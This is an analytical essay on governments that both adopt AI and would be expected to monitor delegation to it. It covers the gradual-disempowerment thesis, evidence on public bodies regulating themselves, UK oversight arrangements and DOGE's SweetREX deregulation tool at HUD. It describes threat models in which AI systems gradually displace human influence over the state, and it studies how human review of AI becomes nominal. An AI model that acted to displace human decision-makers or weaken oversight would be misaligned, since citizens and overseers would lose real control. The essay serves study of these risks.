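# Governments as both adopters of AI and monitors of delegation to AI

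## What it means for a government to delegate to AI, and who might keep watch

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer letters, sort applications and draft rules, and they are also the usual candidates for monitoring its effects on society. Since 2025, some researchers have argued that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any sudden takeover. They call this gradual disempowerment. If they are right, someone has to notice the change while people can still reverse it, and a government that is automating its own offices is awkwardly placed to do that.

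### Adoption, delegation and human review

Adoption means an organisation's use of AI for any task, whether or not the AI affects its decisions. Delegation is narrower and happens when an AI system decides, wholly or in effect, something that a person used to decide.

Suppose an office that pays disability benefits starts by using AI to translate its outgoing letters. The office has adopted AI but delegated almost nothing, because an officer has already decided what each letter will tell the claimant. Next, it lets an AI system rank incoming claims by the likelihood of fraud, and officers open files from the top of the list. Officers still decide every claim, but the system now determines which claims they read with suspicion. If the office can investigate only fifty files a week, the ranking also largely determines who is investigated. When the office later lets the system refuse claims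 and send out the refusals, it has delegated the decision itself.

Human review means that a person checks an AI output before it takes effect. In the benefits office, an officer would have to approve each refusal. How useful that check is depends on whether the officer has the file, the time to read it and the authority to disagree. An officer who approves four hundred refusals a day without opening a file has left the decision to the system, even if the officer signs the letters.

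Canada's federal rules on automated decisions cover systems that assist an officer's judgment as well as those that replace it, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. This includes systems that only produce a score or summary for the officer to see while deciding. The rules exclude decisions that do not directly affect a client's rights, interests or privileges. The fraud ranking would probably fall under these rules, but the translation of a routine letter would not.

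Delegation also differs in how easily an office can take it back. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats delegation as a principal-agent problem, the standard social-science model of someone who hands a task to a more expert party and then has to control that party. The principal can normally revoke the arrangement, but a government that automates its administrative work may lose the in-house expertise it would need to do so. Reversal then becomes difficult even when the system performs badly or the public changes its mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes testing whether delegation stays reversible in practice, not just whether people keep a nominal right to withdraw it. A benefits office that has not assessed a claim by hand for five years would fail this test, even if the law let it switch the system off. Fallback systems, retained staff expertise and rehearsed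 procedures for switching back all make withdrawal easier.

A monitor is a body that measures and reports how much an administration delegates to AI and how this affects human influence, whereas a reviewer looks at one claim. A monitor might report how many refusals the system settles, how often officers overturn its decisions, and whether claimants or legislators can still change the result. An administration that does this itself, or through a body it controls, is self-monitoring. A monitor is independent when the monitored body does not control its appointment, tenure, budget, access to information or publications. Public auditors, ombudsmen, courts and university researchers are all possible monitors, but their powers differ greatly.

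### Why states have needed their people

Courts and newspapers have long experience of badly run benefits offices. The claim that delegation threatens something larger rests on an argument, set out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), about why states treat their populations tolerably well. Elections and public consultations are the visible part of the reason. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suspect that states' dependence on human participation matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it absent. States cannot function without people's taxes, their labour in the economy and in public offices, and their service in the army and the police.

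Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states' reliance on their citizens led to more inclusive and responsive institutions. A state that wants an educated workforce has a reason to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Dictatorships face a weaker version of the same constraint, since even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services. People at every level can also resist. Officials use discretion in applying rules, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders.

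AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems come to produce much of a country's output, the government will draw its revenue from their profits and have less reason to develop its citizens' skills. If machines take over much of policing, intelligence and defence, the government will have less reason to worry about antagonising its police and soldiers, and better surveillance may let it stop protests early. If AI drafts, interprets and applies the law, fewer humans will exercise discretion, and legal texts may become too complex for citizens to use on their own.

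Governments have ordinary reasons to delegate work to AI. Rival states are doing it, and software may cost less than clerks in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems, if governments can control them, do not take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. A ruler may well find that attractive, but staff who can object on principle are one of the checks on a ruler's power.

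The state may come to depend less on the people it governs even if every AI system in government follows its instructions faithfully, including a benefits system that refuses only the claims the regulations exclude. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

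No state has yet tried to do without its people, so Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as a stand-in. These states live on outside income, such as oil revenue, more than on taxing their citizens. Where people pay little tax, they engage less in politics, and the government can spend its oil money on keeping the elite and the army loyal. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays with a closely related thesis, makes the same comparison and argues that states that earn their rents from AI will not need people for revenue.

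The comparison is weaker than either text suggests. Political scientists still dispute how far oil props up authoritarian rule, and there are major exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* lists Norway, Canada and Denmark among major producers that are stable liberal democracies. It also reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours. (The article counts Venezuela as a democracy, based on data from 2000 to 2005, but few would now.) *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?*, UCLA Luskin's 2025 summary of an international governance index, describes Norway as an exception to the "resource curse" whose democratic accountability is still remarkably high. Norway already had a long democratic tradition and a capable civil service when it struck oil. This suggests that income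 from elsewhere does most damage where institutions were already weak.

Oil money, however, replaces taxes but not tax inspectors, judges or conscripts, and Norway still needed Norwegians for those roles. AI could replace both the revenue and the staff, which no oil state has experienced. The oil cases therefore cannot settle the question either way, though they suggest that the institutions a country has before the change will matter a lot.

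Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, life may well improve. Crime falls, petty corruption shrinks and public services work better. Elections continue, but politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and citizens find that little they do alters the outcome. In Rob Wiblin's highlights of the interview, Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI systems and thinks voters may feel better represented for a while as a result. In the extreme case, absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own persistence, treats human involvement as an inefficiency or a security risk, and threatens even basic freedoms. Relative disempowerment is harder to detect, because surveys could show satisfaction with public services rising steadily while it happened.

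### Who would lose power

The most serious objection to this account of the state is that the people at the top may keep their power. Tom Davidson, who researches the risk of AI-assisted coups, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states may stop caring about citizens whose labour they no longer need. But he does not see how the people at the top would also lose out if AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what their principals want. He argues that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful and extremely capable advisers to warn them of what was coming, and are few enough to strike a bargain. The outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe would then be a concentration of power among some humans. Davidson guesses that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either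 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good, given how selfish and incompetent human decision-makers can be.

The best reply is that a government can keep formal power while losing real power. Duvenaud points to the English monarchy, which once held absolute power and ended as a figurehead with little freedom to act. Good advice may not prevent this, since people can foresee a disaster and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. It also matters whom an official AI system serves. Ministers may end up signing whatever it produces if it serves the institution, but if it serves one leader personally, the country has moved some way from a republic towards personal rule.

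The monarchy is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Parliament took much of the Crown's power by force or the threat of it, which resembles a takeover more than a gradual slide. Charles I was deposed and executed after a civil war, and James II fled an invasion that his own subjects had invited. Davidson probably has the stronger argument about the fate of presidents and chief executives. But the two sides agree about ordinary citizens, and it makes little difference to someone whose benefits claim has been refused whether influence has passed to a machine or to the few officials who direct it. Davidson's version arguably gives outsiders more reason to watch the government, because the people running it stand to gain.

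In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection, that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out the strikes, protest movements and political conflict that technological upheavals have repeatedly set off, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. On his reading, Kulveit and colleagues simply assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain a revolt. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better placed than the United States to absorb the shock.

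This is a fair criticism of a paper that leaves little room for resistance, although Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance also needs a grievance that people can see. People notice job losses, but they may not notice a slow shift in who settles benefit claims at an office whose service is getting faster. Davidson's suggestion that society can deal with gradual problems as they emerge has the same difficulty, since it assumes that somebody is measuring them.

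### What to measure, and the burden on the state

For politics, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether humans can understand it. They also propose measuring the role of AI systems in legal processes, policymaking and the security services, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

Legal complexity, AI's role in forming policy and the effect of democratic mechanisms would each take work to quantify. Statutes grew long and tangled well before AI, so a rise in complexity means little without a baseline and a way to separate the causes. AI's role in forming policy is more relevant, but a count of AI tools in a ministry measures adoption, while the concern is delegation. Measuring delegation requires seeing how officials used the output and how often they departed from it, and most of that evidence is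 held inside the administration. The effect of democratic mechanisms matters most and is the hardest to observe. One could check whether a change of governing party, a court ruling or a public consultation still alters what an agency does, but the answer might take years to appear.

The paper acknowledges that it lacks external reference points for much of this. It lists as open questions how to tell AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces them, and at what point human influence becomes critically weakened. Progress since then has been modest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that the losses may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority. The first large empirical study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), examined conversations between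 individuals and AI assistants. It found assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users then appeared to follow word for word. The study focused on individual disempowerment because that was tractable to investigate, so we can infer little about ministries from its results.

Kulveit and colleagues also do not say who should do the measuring. Several of their remedies would fall to governments, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and progressive taxes on AI revenue, but they also explain why relying on governments is risky. If AI takes over most paid work, the state can tax the proceeds and support everyone. That relieves the economic problem, but citizens then live on payments from a state they used to fund, which gives the state economic leverage over them. Regulating AI-made culture carries a similar risk, because it gives the state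 more say over how people understand the world. They call this "shifting the burden". Using a healthy institution to correct a failing one makes everyone more dependent on the healthy one, while it faces the same pressures to replace people.

They do not extend the point to monitoring, but it easily applies there too. Suppose the ministry that runs the system is the public's only source on how many benefit claims AI settles. People then rely on the ministry both for the decisions and for information about who makes them, and the ministry has a conflict of interest in what it reports because it has savings to defend.

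## Why a government that adopts AI has a conflict of interest as its monitor

The case for a monitor outside the administration has five premises. Most are empirical, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

1. Delegation inside government can erode human influence over what the state does. This is a forecast. It would be wrong if elections, appeals and court rulings went on changing what a heavily automated administration does as much as they did before.
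2. Someone has to detect the erosion while people can still reverse it. This is partly a value judgment, because it assumes that human influence is worth keeping. The factual part fails if people notice the loss without anyone measuring it, or if delegation stays easy to undo.
3. By default, the task falls to the executive, the branch of government that runs the departments. It operates the systems and holds the logs, contracts and staff records. The premise is false wherever another body already has a duty to measure delegation and a right to see those records.
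4. The executive gains from delegating. This would be false if automation saved no money, gave ministers no extra control and earned nobody any credit.
5. A body that gains from an activity tends to under-report its costs. Auditors could test this by checking what departments report about their AI systems against the systems themselves. A consistently close match would refute it.
6. Therefore an independent monitor is needed.

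The five premises give a reason to distrust a government's monitoring of its own AI use, but they don't show that an outside body would do better. It could do worse if it understood the systems poorly or got involved too late. Only the record of actual watchdogs can settle whether outside monitoring is an improvement.

In Britain, at least, monitoring the public sector's use of AI seems to fall to the executive by default. In *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, a University of Bristol briefing on the government's 2023 plans for AI regulation, the law professor Albert Sanchez-Graells noted that no regulator had the specific task of monitoring AI adoption in the public sector. The data protection and equality regulators covered only some uses. Ministers who have promised savings from AI have a reason to defend its adoption whether or not the savings arrive.

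### Interest, role and perception

"Conflict of interest" is a loose name for at least three problems, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

In the narrow sense, a conflict of interest exists when a body stands to gain from the activity it reports on. Delegating work to AI can save a government money, give it more control by leaving fewer officials who might object, and bring prestige to whoever launches a successful tool. The savings are the easiest of these to document, while control is harder to observe. Antonia Romeo, who heads the British civil service as Cabinet Secretary, has to hold departments to a cut in back-office costs of at least 16% in real terms by 2029-30, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK cabinet secretary responsibilities include developing ‘curious and engaged civil service’*. She must also ensure that each department has an ambitious plan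 for AI.

Individual public bodies have the same interest. Sanchez-Graells (2024) describes in *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges* how a public body's buyers negotiate safeguards for an AI tool, such as a minimum level of accuracy, but the unit that uses the tool will usually enforce the contract. A benefits office with a long backlog may well prefer to waive the accuracy requirement rather than switch the tool off.

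A conflict of role arises when one office has to both promote an activity and police it, even if nobody gains anything from it. Suppose a digital unit must persuade departments to use AI and also decide what they disclose about that use. Every extra question on the disclosure form slows the rollout, so even a scrupulous official has to trade one duty against the other. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for US agencies' use of AI, is in this position.

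A government can be a poor monitor of its own AI even without a motive to overlook errors, because people who rely on a system stop noticing what it does. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), written for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, describes how this happens with routine tasks that a system performs well. Reviewers have good reason to expect the next output to be right, so their attention lapses and they miss the rare error that deprives someone of a legal entitlement. By this reasoning, human review becomes less effective as the system improves.

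Users can also misjudge how much a system helps them. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment with experienced software developers. The developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still relevant. If skilled people cannot tell whether a tool speeds up their own work, an office's impression of whether its staff or its AI system really makes its decisions deserves little weight.

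An outside monitor would not share the department's interest in savings, and splitting an office in two can separate the job of promoting AI from the job of policing its use. But neither change makes anyone better at noticing problems, especially if the new monitor relies on the same kind of tools. To notice them, someone would have to compare the decisions officers make using the system's advice with a sample they make without it.

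### Is the state a single actor?

The conflict of interest described above applies to the executive, not to the state as a whole. Legislatures, courts and public auditors are also parts of the state, but they do not share the executive's gains from adopting AI. An opposition politician benefits from exposing a failed system, and an auditor builds a reputation by finding waste. A judge who rules against a department loses nothing if its expected savings never arrive.

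Even the executive sometimes publishes unwelcome results about its own AI. Peter Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, announced in *Peter Kyle's speech at CityWeek 2025* that Microsoft's Copilot assistant was saving civil servants 26 minutes a day, a "spectacular" result. The figure came from users' own estimates. The Department for Business and Trade also evaluated Copilot and, as Mackenzie-Gray Scott recounts, found no evidence of improved productivity. A simple version of the under-reporting premise would not predict that the department would publish this finding. But it is probably easier for a department to admit that a tool saves little time than to admit that officials no longer make the decisions.

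The other branches have a motive to scrutinise the government's AI but often lack the information. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that neither Parliament nor the courts are currently in a strong position to do so. A court that rules against one system cannot deal with the same problem across dozens of departments, and people can hardly challenge a system they have never heard of. In a parliamentary system, the government also normally has a majority in the legislature.

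Legislatures sometimes take the agency's side, too. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, recall how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US federal government, resisted two environmental laws to build the Tellico Dam. It lost a series of administrative and court battles, then obtained an exemption through legislation.

### How regulators treat public offenders

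One dam could be an exception. Research on the subject had consisted almost entirely of case studies until the political scientists Konisky and Teodoro tested whether public bodies in general break rules more often than private firms and get away with it more easily.

In their theory, a facility complies with a rule when complying costs less than the expected cost of breaking it. Complying tends to be harder for a public body, because its managers have to win political support for higher charges or new spending, whereas a firm can more easily pass the cost on to customers. Breaking the rule is also less risky for a public body, because regulators are less likely to penalise it and it is more likely to overturn a penalty through political allies. The regulator makes a similar calculation. A fine on a city's water utility falls on the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and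 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cannot credibly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

To test this, Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same rules. They used records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act, and from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They estimated how much public ownership changed the expected number or likelihood of violations, controlling for the facility's type or size, its past violations, the local population's income, poverty and ethnic make-up, and differences between states and years. For enforcement, they looked only at facilities that had broken the rules.

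| Outcome | Public compared with private facilities | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Air: any noncompliance | about 9% more likely | yes |
| Air: high-priority violation | about 20% more likely | yes |
| Water: health violations | 14% more | yes |
| Water: monitoring violations | 29% more | yes |
| Air: any punitive measure after a violation | about 1% less likely | no |
| Air: financial penalty after a violation | about 20% less likely | yes |
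| Water: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely | no |

The violation figures are relative to the average, and the absolute differences are small. Public ownership raised the chance that a power plant or hospital was out of compliance by about one percentage point. It added roughly one monitoring violation a year for every five or six water utilities.

The evidence on violations is fairly strong, but the evidence on lenient punishment is weaker because only one of the three enforcement results was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro reply that their data cover nearly every regulated facility of these types, so the differences they found did occur. That is true, but with results this noisy, ownership may not have caused those differences. When they widened the air pollution analysis to all types of reportable facility, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically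 significant either. Public hospitals and utilities may also take on harder work as providers of last resort, and county-level statistics can only partly correct for that. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

The most relevant result for AI is probably that public utilities did worst on monitoring violations. A utility commits one when it fails to take enough water samples, analyse them properly, report a problem quickly or tell the public. These duties depend far more on management than on the quality of the local river, and they resemble what a department would have to do if it reported on its own AI. The study also cites a 2011 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal government's auditor, which found that states were under-reporting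 drinking water violations to the EPA.

The parallel is limited because most of these cases involve one government regulating another. Local governments owned about 84% of the water utilities, while the EPA and the states enforced the rules. An administration that monitors itself lacks that separation. It would presumably be more lenient, but the study does not test this.

### Splitting the promoter from the overseer

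If fines and threats of closure work badly against public bodies, reorganising them is an obvious alternative. The United States has twice broken up an agency that both promoted and regulated an industry.

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from the reactors, while it continued to produce nuclear weapons. By the early 1970s, critics thought the commission put promotion ahead of safety. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, engineers from its own laboratories voiced doubts. The commission's leaders had played down those doubts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons production to a separate energy agency. It did so partly because of the conflict between the commission's roles, and partly because the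 oil crisis led the White House to want an agency that could concentrate on energy research.

After the split, much of the new regulator's staff came from the old commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that some of the promotional outlook had survived. Reactor safety improved a good deal afterwards, but this was partly due to the shock of the accident and to a new industry body that inspected plants. Other critics think the regulator came to give small risks too much weight against the benefits of nuclear power. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit those benefits.

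The 1974 law also created something close to a comparison group. Private reactors got an outside regulator, but the government's weapons plants stayed under the agency that ran them, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Several of these plants badly contaminated the soil and water around them. In 1989 the FBI raided one, Rocky Flats in Colorado, to look for environmental crimes, and its operating contractor later pleaded guilty. Konisky and Teodoro describe the clean-up left by past government activities as immense. The comparison is rough, because secrecy and the pressure of the arms race would have done damage under any regulator. Still, the weapons plants are a closer parallel to government AI than the private reactors, because the government was running the plants itself.

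The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and enforced drilling safety. That share came to billions of dollars a year, so the service had a conflict of interest as well as a conflict of role. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing eleven workers and causing a vast oil spill. A month later the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the service to be broken up, and by October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, revenue and safety.

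The restructuring helped less than its supporters had hoped. In 2016 the GAO concluded that it had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement. The new safety bureau had to compete with oil companies for people who understood deepwater drilling, and it still answered to the same secretary as the office that sold the leases. A presidential commission on the spill had recommended a more independent safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term, but the department did not go that far. Reorganisation can separate conflicting roles, but it does not give the overseer expertise or protect it from a boss it shares with the office it oversees.

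### The United Kingdom as promoter and overseer

In Britain, a single department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs digital government, promotes AI and writes the rules for how public bodies disclose their use of it. Days after the 2024 election, the new government announced that it would merge its main digital bodies and its Incubator for AI and move them into DSIT. DSIT also published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for spreading AI, as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted when it opened an inquiry. The department also looks after the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which sets out what public bodies should publish about their algorithmic tools.

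A government has good reasons to both adopt AI and monitor delegation to it. The public sector spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology, according to DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025), and that spending is badly fragmented. People who can build AI systems are scarce, and those who build them are well placed to write workable rules about them. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that commerce, banking and travel had become far more convenient over two decades, and that he wanted the same for public services. Someone who waits four months for a benefit decision suffers from the delay whether or not a human is responsible for it.

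Romeo has made the most careful case for adoption. In a message on the Civil Service (2026) blog, she wrote that teams were already using AI to process casework faster and to free up time for complex judgements that only people can make. If so, AI could strengthen human judgment in government. A monitor could test this by checking whether officers in those teams now spend longer on hard cases or simply get through more of them. But Romeo is accountable for the savings targets and the departments' AI plans, and she is launching an award for AI innovation. In November she gave her annual lecture at the London School of Economics on redesigning the state, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026). However honest she is, she would find it harder than an outsider to report that the programme was reducing people's influence.

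The clearest evidence of distorted reporting concerns benefits. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026), MPs dismissed the government's supposed saving of £45 billion a year from digitisation as hype. They warned that such figures demoralise civil servants and encourage them to believe that "over-optimism, rather than achievement and honesty, will be rewarded." The figure covers digitisation in general, although Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) treats it as a claim about AI. Exaggerating savings is different from hiding a loss of human influence, which the committee did not investigate. But an official who learns that optimism is rewarded has little reason to volunteer bad news about either savings or human influence.

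The MPs also found that the government had inadequate data on its digital spending and no overall measures of whether its plans were working. This suggests a more innocent explanation for under-reporting, since a government that cannot say what it spends on software probably does not know how many decisions it leaves to software. An independent monitor would lack the same data, so it would need the power to make departments collect it as well as hand it over.

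Mackenzie-Gray Scott concludes that it is "not suitable" for the government to oversee itself, especially given its close relationships with technology companies. He proposes a public authority that is independent of government and industry and accountable to Parliament. It could block deployments, enforce audits and authorise each use of a system. Sanchez-Graells earlier proposed a similar body, an "AI in the Public Sector Authority", which would license AI systems before public bodies use them.

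Both proposals go well beyond monitoring, so the conflict of roles recurs within the monitoring authority itself. An authority that has approved a system has some reason to find later that the system works well. Sanchez-Graells also wants his proposed authority to plan how to attract digital talent to the public sector, so it would help build the capacity it oversees. Separating measurement from licensing would avoid this, but departments may ignore a body that can only publish figures.

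Mackenzie-Gray Scott's doubt that AI saves the public sector much is in tension with the rest of his case. His doubt is based partly on the Copilot evaluation and other tests of tools that have since improved a great deal. If AI saved nothing, departments would eventually lose interest in delegating to it. The conflict of interest grows as the systems get better, so someone worried about human influence should take the government's hopes for AI more seriously than he does.

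On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wants developers to disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how developers manage those risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He did not propose equivalent checks on ministries that use AI. His main concern was advanced systems that might soon improve themselves without human direction, so the omission is not hypocritical. But he also said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, which assumes that someone can tell whether officials in those governments still make the decisions. A single new Cabinet committee, which he will chair, will be responsible for both unlocking AI's opportunities and managing it safely.

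The same announcement gives a small example of a government regulating others before itself. A recent cyberattack, which Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled, hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most state benefits. The government is tightening cybersecurity law for health, energy and water services, requiring them to report serious attacks within 24 hours and toughening fines for those that neglect security, but it has promised only to review whether the new rules should apply to its own services.

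## When an AI recommendation becomes the decision: US regulatory review since 2025

In 2025, staff at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) received spreadsheets in which an AI system had already recommended which department regulations to delete. Their task was to agree or object. The system, SweetREX, came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. DOGE staff promised that people would control every decision.

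HUD has released enough of SweetREX's instructions and sales slides to show what information, time and authority those reviewers had.

### How the United States makes and repeals a rule

Congress often leaves the details of a law to a federal agency, which fills them in by issuing regulations, also called rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment, and then issues a final rule with its reasons. The agency must consider and respond to significant comments (The Conference Board, *Can DOGE Use AI for Deregulation?*, 2025). OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the more important rules before agencies publish them.

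To repeal a rule, an agency must normally follow the same steps, but there are two faster routes. A direct final rule skips the proposal and takes effect unless someone objects, which suits corrections and the removal of obsolete provisions. An interim final rule takes effect on publication, and the agency collects comments afterwards.

Courts can strike down a rule or a repeal as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. The Supreme Court set out the leading version of this test in 1983, when it found that the Reagan administration had not adequately explained its repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. An existing rule therefore stands by default, and an agency that wants to remove it has to justify the repeal.

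### From spreadsheet to final rule

SweetREX takes its name from Christopher Sweet, who joined DOGE's team at HUD as a third-year undergraduate. The magazine WIRED reported that he worked there with Scott Langmack, who came from a property technology start-up. Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the administration, obtained the files through public records requests, which it describes in *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. They include a guide for reviewers, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, and a presentation that calls the tool an "AI solution for regulation extermination." In these files, the process runs as follows:

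1. The AI compares each section of a regulation with the statutes behind it and marks the section as "statutorily required" or not. It also flags individual clauses for deletion and explains its findings.
2. Policy staff respond in yellow cells of the spreadsheet. They can agree, disagree or exclude the section from the exercise, and departmental lawyers then review their answers.
3. The AI turns the completed spreadsheet into a marked-up regulation, a proposed rule and a direct final rule. Lawyers edit these and send them to OIRA.
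4. After the public has commented, the AI groups the comments by argument and drafts responses. Lawyers select the arguments that they want in the final rule.
5. The AI drafts the final rule and emails it to the user within a few minutes, for staff to edit and submit.

DOGE scheduled the last two functions for August and September 2025, so any sections it counted as finished in July had gone through the earlier steps at most.

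### Agreeing takes less work than objecting

DOGE told reviewers to treat the AI's proposed deletions as "the default case". How much work a reviewer then had to do depended on whether they agreed with the deletion.

| AI's finding | Reviewer's answer | Reasons to write | Further policy review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | Agree, delete | None | None, apart from recommending a type of rule and naming a contact |
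| Not required | Disagree, keep | Three or four sentences | Check the section for clauses to delete |
| Required | Agree, keep | None | Check the section for clauses to delete |
| Required | Disagree, delete | About one sentence | None, apart from recommending a type of rule and naming a contact |

A reviewer who accepts a deletion can move on almost at once, but one who wants to keep the section must explain why, ideally by showing that its subject is essential to the department's core mission, its legal obligations or the integrity of the programme. This standard is demanding because many sensible rules are useful but not essential. Even then, the reviewer must look for parts of the section to delete.

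Writing three or four sentences to reject a deletion is little work for someone who knows the rule, but the total grows with the number of deletions. DOGE reported that the tool had handled 1,083 sections at HUD. Suppose the AI had marked half of them for deletion. Staff could have accepted every deletion without writing anything, but rejecting them all would have taken about 1,900 sentences.

The spreadsheet also reverses the legal burden. An agency is legally required to justify a repeal to the public and the courts, but inside HUD the AI supplied that justification, and an official who wanted to leave a rule unchanged had to argue for keeping it that way.

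This default has a reasonable political defence. Voters elected a president who had promised to cut regulation, and officials who have administered a rule for years may defend it out of habit. Legislatures use a similar default in sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless they renew it. But legislators choose which laws get a sunset clause, whereas SweetREX's finding determines which sections staff have to defend. The default therefore gives weight to an AI output that nobody has yet checked.

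The reviewers' authority was also weaker than DOGE's slides suggested. DOGE told staff in one slide that they were in full control of which regulations stayed or went. But the guide described their answers as "suggested changes" that DOGE's team would go over with them, sometimes with a lawyer present. The guide did include real safeguards, since the head of the policy group and the lead counsel had to sign off on each section, and a later reviewer could flag a conflict with an earlier one. However, it did not settle who would prevail if DOGE and the policy group still disagreed, and it allowed staff to call for a substantive rewrite only "as a last resort".

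### Policy judgments in a legal format

Finding that a rule is not "statutorily required" does not settle whether to keep it, because a rule can be lawful even if no statute requires it. Congress might tell HUD to keep subsidised flats safe without mentioning window guards. A rule requiring window guards would then be lawful, and perhaps wise. Agencies write many rules of this kind because Congress leaves the details to them. The guide blurs the distinction between a rule that no statute requires and one that no statute authorises. It first describes a section as not statutorily required, then refers to keeping a section that "lacks a statutory basis".

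The AI also applied nine criteria. According to the guide, DOGE derived them from an executive order on deregulation and from *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its statute. Four of the criteria are legal tests, such as whether a rule exceeds the best reading of the statute, though lawyers often disagree about how to apply them. A fifth covers rules that merely repeat the statute, and a sixth covers rules that treat people differently by race.

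The other three are openly matters of policy: whether a rule's private costs appear to outweigh its public benefits, whether it impedes innovation or economic development, and whether it places undue burdens on businesses. The guide presents all nine as criteria for "determining compliance", and the spreadsheet listed flagged text in fields labelled "Non Compliant". An official who thought a rule was worth its cost could therefore seem to be defending a legal violation.

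The AI needed evidence of both costs and benefits to weigh them. The slide on its inputs lists the statutes behind each regulation, but no economic data, court rulings or records of why HUD adopted it. Basic economic estimates were planned, according to another slide, with more complex ones to follow in a month or so. At first, the AI probably based its cost judgments on the legal text and what it had learned in training.

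The AI tool also made legal mistakes. Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* reproduces parts of a July 2025 Washington Post report in which a HUD employee said the AI had wrongly found, in a couple of places, that a regulation went beyond its statute. Human review caught these errors, but the employee's account does not establish how many others got through.

Language models have improved greatly since then, so a current one would probably misread fewer statutes. But even perfect legal research could not determine whether window guards are worth their cost. Reviewers who come to trust the AI on the law may also become more willing to accept its policy judgments, which appear in the same spreadsheet.

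### The time left for review

One of DOGE's slides compares the average time each regulatory section takes with and without AI. Drafting the proposal falls from 10 hours to half an hour, handling public comments from 10 hours to 12 minutes, and drafting the final rule from 10 hours to half an hour.

These three stages add up to 30 hours by hand and 1.2 with AI, which would be a 96% saving and a 25-fold increase in output. But DOGE claimed a 93% saving and a fifteenfold increase, which fit a fall from 36 hours to 2.4. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* (2026) gives the same totals. The remaining 6 hours by hand and 1.2 with AI would be the first stage, in which staff research the statute and choose what to keep.

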